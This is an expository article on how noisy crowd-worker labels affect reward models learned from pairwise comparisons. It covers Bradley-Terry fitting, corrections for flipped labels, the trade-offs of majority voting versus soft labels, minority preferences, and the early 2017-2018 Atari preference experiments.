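# Noisy crowd labels in reward learning from comparisons: majority voting, "not sure" answers and what a policy can still learn

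## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what wrong labels do to it

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error. A reward function scores what happens when the program acts, and training shifts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards whatever scores well. In a video game, the score on the screen can serve as the reward, but for most of what people want from a machine, nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled reward learning from comparisons up to modern neural networks, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Any simple formula over the robot's sensor readings is likely to reward some behaviour that doesn't scramble the egg.

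A person who can't write a formula for the reward can still tell which of two attempts looks better. Preference-based reinforcement learning learns the reward from such comparisons. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is commonly used to train chatbots. Developers often buy the comparisons from crowd workers, who earn a small fee per task on an online platform and sometimes make mistakes. Some of these mistakes cancel out, but others end up in the learned reward, and the policy then trains on them.

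### The two steps

The method first trains a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to give preferred items higher scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy, using the reward model's score in place of the missing reward. In the 2017 system, a person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. The database stores a choice as full weight on the chosen clip and a tie as half weight on each, and leaves out pairs the person declined to compare. The reward model and the policy train at the same time, so the policy keeps supplying new clips as it improves.

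With language models, the two items are usually answers to the same prompt. Much of the recent evidence on wrong labels comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO takes an answer's reward to be a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, and it fits this reward to the comparisons. Wrong labels enter DPO and reward-model training through the same formula.

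That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the reward over each clip, call the totals R(A) and R(B), and let d = R(A) − R(B) be the gap. The model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. To fit the rewards, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

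loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie. Suppose the reward model currently gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1. The gap is 2. If the worker chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the worker chose B, it is 2.13, and training will narrow the gap to bring it down. Only differences count: adding 10 to every clip's total changes nothing.

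If many workers judge the same pair and a share q of them choose A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A equals q. The fitted gap is then ln(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of q. For example, if 88 workers in 100 choose A, the fitted gap is 1.99.

The fit estimates the size of a gap from how inconsistently people choose. If every worker chose A every time, q would be 1 and the fit would push the gap up without limit. The Bradley-Terry model therefore already includes a good deal of randomness, and randomness of that sort does little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the model, of which 33.6% differed from what a perfectly consistent labeller would have answered. The scaling trend was the same as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that more comparisons may be needed to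 average out the noise. These errors occurred in exactly the proportions that the fitting procedure assumes, but crowd workers' errors may not.

### Where wrong labels come from

Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let a customer split a job into thousands of small tasks and pay whoever takes them. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers supplied the roughly 14 million annotations in ImageNet, a picture collection used in much of modern computer vision. The pay per task is low. For example, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, offered three cents for a batch of ten small pictures, plus bonuses for volume.

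Some wrong labels are slips, where the worker knows the answer but hits the wrong button. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, imitates slips with a synthetic labeller, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward but reverses 10% of its answers, whatever the pair. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute random clicking to inattention or lack of expertise. Random clicking has much the same effect as slips. A worker who guesses is right half the time, so guessing on 20% of the pairs amounts to reversing 10% of the answers. Someone who always clicks the left-hand clip does no more damage than a guesser, provided the platform randomizes which clip appears on the left.

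Confusing clips also cause wrong labels. Two clips of nearly equal quality are hard to tell apart. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by multiplying the reward gap by a constant for the labeller's care, then using the logistic function of the result as the probability of a correct label. Clips can also be confusing when the gap is large, because the decisive event may last only a fraction of a second, or a labeller who has never played the game may not understand it.

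Workers can also share a misunderstanding. Lee and colleagues include a short-sighted labeller, which gives each moment of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the moment after it. Suppose two clips each last twenty steps, and clip A earns 3 points at the first step while clip B earns 1 point at the last. The short-sighted labeller values A at about 0.41 and B at 1, so ten people with this habit would all vote for B, the worse clip. Workers can also share a bias about the source of an answer. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's whatever their quality, a bias that shuffling the sides does not remove.

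Some labels that look wrong reflect real differences in preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and nobody has made a mistake. Real cases appear to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements in human-labelled preference data into ten categories and traced most of the disagreements to matters such as underspecified tasks and response style. When disagreements have these causes, treating the minority's labels as errors means choosing whose preferences count.

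### Accuracy and agreement

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a known reference, such as a game's score. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labellers give the same answer. Most preference data have no reference, so researchers can directly measure only agreement.

If two workers err independently and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Workers who are 80% accurate therefore agree only 68% of the time, so moderate agreement is compatible with decent workers. But accuracy can't be inferred from agreement alone, because workers who are right only 20% of the time also agree 68% of the time. Workers who share a misunderstanding always agree on the wrong answer, and workers with opposite tastes may rarely agree even though none of them is wrong.

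Wei and colleagues could check both quantities because they used pictures with known answers. Three workers labelled each of 50,000 pictures with one of ten classes (frog, truck and so on). Individual labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and all three workers agreed on 60.3% of the pictures. If errors at those rates had been independent, the workers would have agreed on at most 56%, so the errors must have been concentrated on particular pictures. Agreement was still a good guide to the right answer here, because all three workers gave the same wrong answer on only about half a per cent of pictures (calculated by subtraction from the published figures).

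That reassurance does not carry over to comparisons. With ten classes, two workers who mislabel the same picture usually choose different wrong labels, so their disagreement exposes the error. A forced choice between A and B has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken workers always agree. Even with many classes, the most popular answer can be wrong. In a companion set with 100 classes, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was incorrect. The reference labels are also imperfect. Some of the "errors" were pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which workers had labelled "man" but whose reference label was "flatfish".

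Software for finding wrong labels has a similar limit, because it flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. Pan and colleagues ran such a tool on public preference datasets. In three human-annotated sets, it flagged 3.6% (HelpSteer), 39% (HH-RLHF) and 48% (SHP) of the labels. A figure near one half may reflect a poor model or differences in taste as much as careless labeling.

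### What random flips do to the reward

Random errors, those that are independent between workers and favour neither answer, are the easiest to analyse. Suppose labels come out reversed with probability e, the flip rate, whatever the pair. The record shows A in two cases: the person prefers A and no flip occurs, or the person prefers B and a flip occurs. The observed probability is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

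With e = 0.2, q can never leave the range from 0.2 to 0.8, however lopsided the pair. Take a true gap of 2. Then p = 0.881 and q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.728. Ordinary fitting sets the gap to the log-odds of q, which is 0.99. For a true gap of 4, p = 0.982, q = 0.789 and the fitted gap is 1.32. Doubling the true gap has added only a third to the fitted one. The same arithmetic for other cases:

| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips |
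|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, the fitted reward gap never exceeds ln 4, or about 1.39, however large the true gap is. Flips therefore compress large gaps far more than small ones. Multiplying all the fitted gaps by one constant can't undo this, so it matters more than a uniform shrinking would.

Wrong labels also make the pairs inconsistent with each other. Suppose clips A, B and C have rewards 4, 2 and 0. The observed frequencies correspond to gaps of 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C. But a reward is one number per clip, so the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.98. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, minimising the total loss gives gaps of about 0.79 between A and B and between B and C, and about 1.58 between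 A and C. That reward understates how often workers pick A over B (69%, against 73% in the labels) and overstates how often they pick A over C (83%, against 79%). More data would not remove these errors, because no reward can match all three frequencies.

Uniform flips preserve the order of the clips while e stays below one half. Rearranging the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so the clip that people truly prefer also wins more often in the recorded labels. For many clips fitted jointly, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labellers compare all pairs equally often and data are unlimited, the fitted reward ranks items by their average win rate against all the others. Uniform flips turn every average win rate w into e + (1 − 2e)w, which does not change the ranking.

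*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem and warns that it may fail without the condition about equal comparisons. It can fail even when every label has the same chance of being flipped. For example, suppose A has reward 4, B 3.8, D 1.9 and C 0, and people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned reward puts A 1.32 above C. The gaps between B and D and between D and C shrink only from 1.9 to about 0.95 each, so B lands 1.91 above C and ranks above A. Systems that pick informative pairs to show people, as the 2017 system did, do not sample pairs evenly.

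A policy can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. In an example from *AnyRank* (2026), one policy scores 1 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The second policy has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but it loses 70% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the first above it even though every label is correct. Similarly, in the Pell Grant case, a large group with a mild preference outvotes a small group with a great deal at stake.

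Nishimori and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting with a single choice to make, optimising against any reward that ranks the options correctly improves on the starting policy. This guarantee is weak. A policy that must weigh a rare large gain against frequent small ones also needs the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and flipped labels distort the largest gaps most.

All of this assumes unlimited labels. With a finite set, a neural network also fits individual wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy. Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit had the larger reward. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without flips to 73.9% with 20% of labels flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped. Larger models can be less sensitive to wrong labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a language-model reward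 model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores 0.5, after half its training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones. But an arbitrary label is correct about half the time, so this corruption was closer to a flip rate of 25% than 50%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If e is known, training can correct for the flips by using (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) in place of p as the likelihood of each recorded answer. With e = 0.2, an observed frequency of 0.728 corresponds to p = (0.728 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.88, a gap of 2, and an observed 0.789 corresponds to a gap of 4, so the gaps add up again. More generally, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that, given the right flip rates, the corrected loss on flipped data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. The 2017 system already used a fixed correction of this kind, which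 assumed a 10% chance of a random answer.

The correction gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the reward model. If the model scores A above B by 4 and the label favors B, the ordinary loss reduces the gap with a gradient of size 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss has a gradient of only 0.05, because a flipped label is now a much more likely explanation than a real preference for B.

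Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the corrected likelihood gives a biased estimate of the clean loss. Their alternative takes (1 − e) times the loss on the recorded label, subtracts e times the loss on the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. Averaged over flips, this equals the clean loss. They are right about the bias, but by Xu and colleagues' theorem, the reward that minimizes the loss from the corrected likelihood is still correct as long as e is correct.

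Chowdhury and colleagues calculate, for a simplified class of policies, that training on flipped labels still takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as training on clean ones. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2, and 25 times at 0.4. In one experiment they trained a model to write positive film reviews, used an automatic sentiment scorer as the true reward, and flipped comparisons with probability 0.4. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model reached a mean reward of 0.78. With the correction, the mean reward was 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. The correction recovered much of the loss from severe noise, but the test was built to suit the method, because the experimenters set the flip rate themselves, applied it evenly and removed near-ties beforehand.

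Nishimori and colleagues also show how to learn the reward without knowing e. They use losses for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always sum to the same constant K. If ℓ is the loss on the correct label, the average loss under flips is (1 − e)ℓ + e(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2e)ℓ + eK. This is the clean loss, rescaled and shifted, so the best reward stays the same. On the digit pairs with 40% flips, one such loss reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary loss. However, these losses recover only the order of the rewards, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

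### When errors depend on the pair

People do not flip all pairs at the same rate. Wei and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for pictures, that workers mislabel all pictures of a class at the same rates. They grouped pictures of the same class by appearance and compared the workers' errors in each group with synthetic errors at the same average rates. The error patterns differed far more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). In training, a standard correction that relies on average error rates per class did 4 to 7 percentage points worse on the human labels than on the synthetic ones.

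Error rates can vary between pairs without distorting the learned reward. If accuracy rises with the reward gap along the logistic curve, as in the simulated labelling of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model in which every reward is multiplied by the same constant. Ordinary fitting then recovers the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Error rates that don't follow this curve can distort the order, the relative gaps or both.

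Correcting for label noise can make the proportions between reward gaps worse, even when the average flip rate is right. Suppose workers flip 5% of the labels on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, 20% on average. A then wins 93% of the time on an easy pair with a true gap of 4, and 57% of the time on a hard pair with a true gap of 1. Fitting each pair by itself without correction gives gaps of 2.65 and 0.28, a ratio of more than 9 to 1 when the true ratio is 4 to 1. The correction with e = 0.2 raises the hard gap to only 0.47, but it pushes the easy gap up without limit because it cannot produce a frequency above 80%.

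Uneven random error can also reverse the order. Suppose clip X has reward 4 but is so hard to judge that workers flip 45% of the labels on any pair that includes it. Clips Y and Z have rewards 2 and 0 and are clear enough that workers flip no labels between them. X beats Y 54% of the time and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 88% of the time. Most labels are right on every pair, but Y's average win rate is 67% and X's is 54%, so by Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem the fitted reward ranks Y first. In this example, a majority vote over enough workers would label each pair correctly and restore the order.

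Xu and colleagues tested corrections for wrong labels in such conditions. They reversed labels in a public dataset of language-model answers according to features of each pair, such as answer length, and trained a small language model on the result. With 40% of the labels reversed, plain DPO picked the better answer in 51.9% of clean test pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, which uses one flip rate for all pairs, reached only 47.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A version that learned a separate flip rate for each pair reached 70.8%. That last figure probably overstates how well the approach works, because the flips followed a formula based partly on answer length, and the correction could use length too.

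Results on real preference data are consistent with this, though less precise. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) argues that traditional noise-handling methods suit preference data poorly because they do not account for the individual pair. Reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength did improve the reward model on held-out data.

A pair's labels alone don't determine its flip rate, because the observed frequency e + (1 − 2e)p contains two unknowns. If 35% of workers choose A, most people may prefer B, or most may prefer A but something about the pair misleads them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires outside information, either pairs with known answers or features that predict where people go wrong.

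Shared error occurs when most labellers are misled about the same pair. The flip rate e then exceeds one half, 1 − 2e becomes negative, and the recorded preference is reversed. Suppose the true reward gap is 2, so that 88% of people would prefer clip A if they looked properly, but a common misreading reverses 70% of the answers. Then A wins only 35% of the recorded votes, and the fitted gap is −0.63. The worse clip now has the higher reward, so policy training will favour it. More votes make the correct majority more likely when errors are random and the flip rate is below one half, but on this pair a thousand more would only give a more precise estimate of the 35%.

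## What majority voting gains and what it costs

The usual remedy for unreliable workers is to show each pair to several of them and keep the most common answer. The theory behind this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 when a larger jury reaches better verdicts. His jury theorem assumes that a question has one right answer, that each voter is right with the same probability a, and that voters err independently. If a is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be. If a is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does best.

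Suppose each voter is independently right with probability a, and two voters join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if it was decided by one vote, so suppose the other votes cancel out. The deciding voter was wrong with probability 1 − a, and both new voters are right with probability a², so they correct an error with probability (1 − a)a². They overturn a correct result with probability a(1 − a)². Adding them therefore makes the majority more accurate exactly when a exceeds one half.

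### Six votes per pair

Suppose six workers judge each pair, as in the 2019 Atari study, and each worker is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly k workers are right is the number of ways to choose k workers from six, times 0.7^k × 0.3^(6−k). That gives 11.8% for six right answers, 30.3% for five and 32.4% for four, so the majority is right on about 74% of pairs. The vote ties three to three on 19% of pairs, and the majority is wrong on 7%. Excluding ties, the majority is right on about 91% of pairs.

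Reaching that 91% requires dropping the tied pairs, nearly a fifth of the total. If a coin toss settles the ties instead, six workers reach 83.7% accuracy over all pairs, exactly the same as five. With only two votes per pair, the rule for ties can determine the labels for much of the dataset. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons of language-model answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so the "expert majority" label for half the dataset depends on the rule for ties.

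The same calculation for other levels of accuracy:

| One worker right | Majority right | Tied vote | Majority wrong | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 98.2% |
| 70% | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.0% | 91.4% |
| 60% | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 75.2% |
| 55% | 44.2% | 30.3% | 25.5% | 63.4% |

Six votes add 21 percentage points for workers who are right 70% of the time, but only 8 for workers at 55%. More votes can make up for weak workers, but the number required grows roughly with 1/(a − ½)², where a is the workers' accuracy. Reaching 90% accuracy takes nine votes per pair for workers at 70%, about 40 at 60% and about 160 at 55%. Workers come close to guessing on pairs of nearly equal quality, so voting helps least there, but a wrong label on such a pair also does the least harm.

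A plain majority vote counts every worker equally, which can be a mistake when their accuracies differ. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) analyzes three workers with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. If p is 70%, the best worker alone is more accurate than the majority vote when d exceeds about 9 percentage points. The usual solution is to weight workers by their estimated reliability.

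### When workers make the same mistake

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on most pairs, but one pair in five contains something misleading, such as a spectacular move that loses points, and only 30% of workers judge it correctly. A single vote is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). Here is what further votes do, compared with workers who are right 70% of the time on every pair:

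| Votes per pair | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 80% |

When labelers share errors, accuracy levels off at about 80%, because the majority is eventually right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every misleading one. Accuracy falls slightly for the largest groups because they almost never get a misleading pair right by luck, as small groups sometimes do.

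Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. About one unanimous six-vote verdict in 160 is wrong when errors are independent, compared with one in ten in the shared-error example. Clearer instructions might fix these shared errors, but adding more workers with the same instructions would not. Much of the experimental evidence on repeated labels leaves out shared errors. Sheng and colleagues, for example, expected real workers to make correlated errors but simulated independent ones.

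### Six votes on ten pairs, or one vote on sixty?

With a fixed number of votes, each extra vote on one pair leaves one fewer for the others. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that having every worker label every item costs too much, so many items end up with too few labels for a meaningful vote. With 60 votes from workers who are right 70% of the time, a buyer can label 60 pairs once each and get about 42 right labels and 18 wrong ones, or collect six votes on each of ten pairs and get about seven right labels, one wrong one and two ties.

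Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate of how many extra comparisons flipped labels require implies that a label with flip rate e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a clean label. The 60 single votes are then worth 60 × 0.16 = 9.6 clean labels. The six-vote majorities leave about 8.1 untied pairs with a flip rate of 0.086, which are together worth 5.6 clean labels. By this measure, single votes are worth more than the majorities at any accuracy above one half, if new pairs cost nothing.

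Collecting several votes per pair can be the better use of a budget when the pairs themselves cost money. Suppose a vote costs one unit, a pair costs three, and workers are right 60% of the time. Eight units then buy either two pairs with one vote each, together worth 0.08 of a clean label, or one pair with five votes, worth 0.13.

Sheng and colleagues tested those same conditions. They took 12 standard classification datasets, hid the true labels, simulated workers who were right 60% of the time, and trained decision trees on the answers. For the same money, five-vote majorities beat single labels on 11 of the datasets and tied on the other. They also found a case where the exchange rate does not hold. On a mushroom dataset, with 60% accuracy and free items, buying more votes on the same 100 examples beat buying single votes on new ones, probably because a decision tree trained on labels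 that are 40% wrong fits many of the errors and so gains little from more labels of the same kind. At 80% accuracy and with 50 starting examples, new examples won.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) showed in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that a better training method shifts the balance back towards single labels. Their method trains a model on the raw labels and treats its predictions as provisional answers. It estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with those predictions, then retrains the model with each possible answer weighted by its estimated probability of being correct. This works even if no two workers label the same item, as long as each worker labels many items. For a two-way choice and equally reliable workers, their bound on the model's error favours one label per item once worker accuracy reaches 82.5%.

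In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, single labels did best even when workers were much less accurate, but that finding transfers poorly to comparisons. In one test, 20% of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed among ten classes of picture. Only 28% of the labels were right, but the correct class still stood out because the wrong labels were spread over the nine others. In a choice between A and B, all the wrong answers would be the same. The result also depended on the method used. With a standard technique that grades workers only against each other, going from one label per picture to five still helped. A more reassuring test used real crowd annotations of objects in photographs. With a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations, collecting one per photograph again worked best.

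For language models, new pairs are usually cheap to generate, and most of the expense is paying people to read them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reward models, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. This favours collecting one vote on each of many pairs over collecting several votes on the same pair. The case for single votes is weaker for clips of a physical robot, because somebody has to run the robot to produce new clips.

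There is little direct evidence from preference data, but it supports the same conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, used pairs from user traffic, each judged by three annotators. In the two settings reported, models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with unanimous test labels 71.0% and 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% and 72.1% for models trained on all three labels. The two extra votes tripled the labelling and brought no measurable gain. The experiment did not use the saved votes to label new pairs, so it probably understates the case for single labels.

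Repeated votes were useful for testing, however. Trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones when scored against single random labels. Any noisy test set has this problem, since even a perfect reward model scores only 70% if the test labels are right 70% of the time. The unanimous pairs gave a clearer measure, though they are likely to be easier. A developer with a limited budget therefore has good reason to buy one vote per pair for training and several votes per pair for a smaller test set.

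The advice may change for very large training sets. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained language models on five question-answering tasks, with good labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set brought almost no improvement, while curated pairs kept helping. Neither experiment varied the number of votes per pair, but both suggest that making labels cleaner eventually helps more than adding more of them.

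A buyer also doesn't have to buy the same number of votes for every pair. The algorithm in Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds*, starts with three votes and adds another only while that vote could overturn the result or bring it close to a tie. The simplest version stops as soon as four of six possible votes agree. With workers who are 70% accurate, this takes 5.2 votes per pair on average and gives exactly the same majority labels as collecting all six. Sixty votes then cover 11 or 12 pairs instead of ten.

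Choosing which items to send back for more votes can save a good deal more. In Sheng and colleagues' simulations with workers who were right 60% of the time, the trained models averaged 73.7% accuracy when every item got an equal number of votes. They averaged 79.5% when the extra votes went to items on which both the existing votes and the trained model were unsure. Buying more votes wherever the split was most even did badly in the long run. With workers this accurate, a split of 600 to 400 is overwhelming evidence for the majority answer, but this rule keeps buying votes for the item because the split is still fairly even. It also never returns to an item on which the first three workers agreed on the wrong answer.

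### What a 4–2 split and a 6–0 split have in common

A majority vote records only which option won, whether the annotators were almost evenly split or unanimous. The lost detail matters because a Bradley-Terry fit estimates the size of the reward gap between two options from how often people disagree.

Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 2, and so predicts that 88% of people will choose A. If A wins the vote, a majority label sets y to 1 in the loss, and training widens the gap whatever the split was. A soft label instead sets y to the vote share. With a 4–2 split, y is 0.67 and training narrows the gap towards ln 2, or 0.69. With a 6–0 split, y is 1 and training still widens the gap. Soft labels work with the same loss. Because that loss is linear in y, training on the vote share is the same as training on six separate comparisons, each with a sixth of the weight.

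Majority labels also inflate reward differences. If 70% of people choose A on a certain kind of pair, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. With six votes per pair, the majority chooses A on 91% of the untied pairs, which raises the gap to 2.36. With 20 votes per pair, the gap would be even larger, although people's preferences would be the same.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed this effect for a simple classifier that scores each item by a weighted sum of its features. They assumed that workers vote independently, each choosing the positive class with a probability given by the logistic function of the item's true score. With m votes on each item, majority labels make the fitted scores too large by a factor that grows like √m. The variance of the fitted rule falls in proportion to 1/m if the fit uses every vote, but only in proportion to 1/√m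 if it uses majorities. With many votes per item, the majority on most items is nearly certain in advance, and only the nearly balanced items still help to locate the boundary between the classes.

In the same model, with a large sample, a fixed number of votes gives the same amount of information whether the votes are on distinct items or repeated ones, as long as the fit uses every vote. Majority voting wastes information because it collapses the votes on each item into one label.

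Results on real votes matched the predictions. One dataset had 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 Mechanical Turk votes on each. Using all the votes gave fewer errors than using majorities, and the predicted probabilities were closer to the actual vote shares. In a second dataset, with about 50 labels per picture, the two approaches hardly differed overall because workers were unanimous on more than 80% of the pictures. They did differ on the 441 pictures where at most 90% of workers agreed. On the birds, Cheng and colleagues measured errors against the workers' votes rather than the true species, so a mistake that most workers shared would have counted as correct.

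The most direct test for language models is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on five-point scales, with about three raters per response, and trained models on the toxicity ratings with DPO. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority rating. Some of that advantage may come from having about three times as many training records. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned what the raters wanted more accurately.

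Majority labels have an advantage when workers' answers don't follow the assumed curve. A fit on vote shares can then rank a confusing clip below worse ones, and taking the majority over enough workers removes this distortion. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, when the assumed curve is wrong, extra votes per item eventually stop improving the fit that uses them all, while the majority fit keeps improving at its slower rate. In Sheng and colleagues' simulations, however, a method that kept the uncertainty in the votes did at least as well as majority labels when workers were right 60% of the time, and about as well when they were right 80% of the time.

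It makes sense to store every vote, because a developer can compute a majority from the votes but can't recover the votes from a majority. Few public datasets let developers choose between the two. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses vote shares as soft labels, needed at least two independent annotators per response and found that many open datasets don't provide them. *ResponseRank* (2025) drew one of MultiPref's four votes at random for each training pair to imitate typical RLHF data, and kept the majority label for evaluation.

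### Minorities with different preferences

Majority voting removes a consistent minority preference as effectively as it removes random errors, because the arithmetic is the same whether people disagree by mistake or by taste. Suppose that nobody errs, but 70% of people like short answers and 30% like long ones. If six random people vote on each pair of a short and a long answer, the long one wins outright on 7% of all pairs, or 9% of the pairs without a tie, although 30% of people prefer long answers. With more votes per pair, the long answers' share of wins falls towards zero.

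A small panel's votes can't show whether a dissenting annotator holds a different view or made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three annotators had each classified as hateful, offensive or neither. It concedes that a 2–1 split may reflect a different threshold for hatefulness or one person misreading the post. It finds that models trained on the majority labels are overconfident on posts with split votes, and suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that reward models have the same problem.

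In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings then differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on the measures tested. The majority view therefore depends partly on whom the developer recruits. Agreement on toxicity was also low within each group, so majority voting would still override many raters on a panel balanced by sex, race and politics.

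Vote shares keep the 30% in the training data and give short answers a modest lead of 0.85 instead of an inflated one. But each answer still gets a single reward, and a policy that maximises it will write short answers for everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this point more generally: a method can take account of diverse preferences and still select one target. Serving both groups requires, for example, a separate reward for each or a policy that asks the user.

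It also requires knowing that there are two groups, so a developer needs to record who cast each vote. Independent mistakes come from different workers from pair to pair. But if the same workers keep dissenting together on the same kind of pair, they probably share a preference or a misunderstanding, and the developer can ask them which it is.

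## Contractors comparing short clips of games and robots, 2017 and 2018

Two early experiments paid people to compare short clips of a program's behaviour, trained neural networks on the answers, and checked the resulting policies against a known score. Only one contractor judged each pair, so there was no majority vote to catch mistakes before they entered the training data. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind ran the first for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and an overlapping team extended it to harder games in 2018.

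Both teams used Atari games, and the first also used simulated robots, because these tasks come with a reward. The researchers hid this reward during training, for example by blacking out the score on the screen, and then used it to grade the policies. The Atari reward model took four small greyscale frames as input and had at most a few hundred thousand weights, whereas reward models for chatbots now often have billions.

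### Four possible answers

Contractors saw two clips at a time, side by side, and had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The clips were 1.5 seconds long for robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. An answer took three to five seconds on average, so one task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

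Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. Atari contractors had to play the game for five minutes before they started. A short guide listed good and bad events for each task, such as hitting an enemy ship (good) and getting hit (very bad) in the shooting game BeamRider. Contractors were also told to ignore how the program had got into its situation, so a clip earned no credit for extra lives or a more advanced level. This rule fits the reward model, which counts only the reward within each clip, not how promising the position is.

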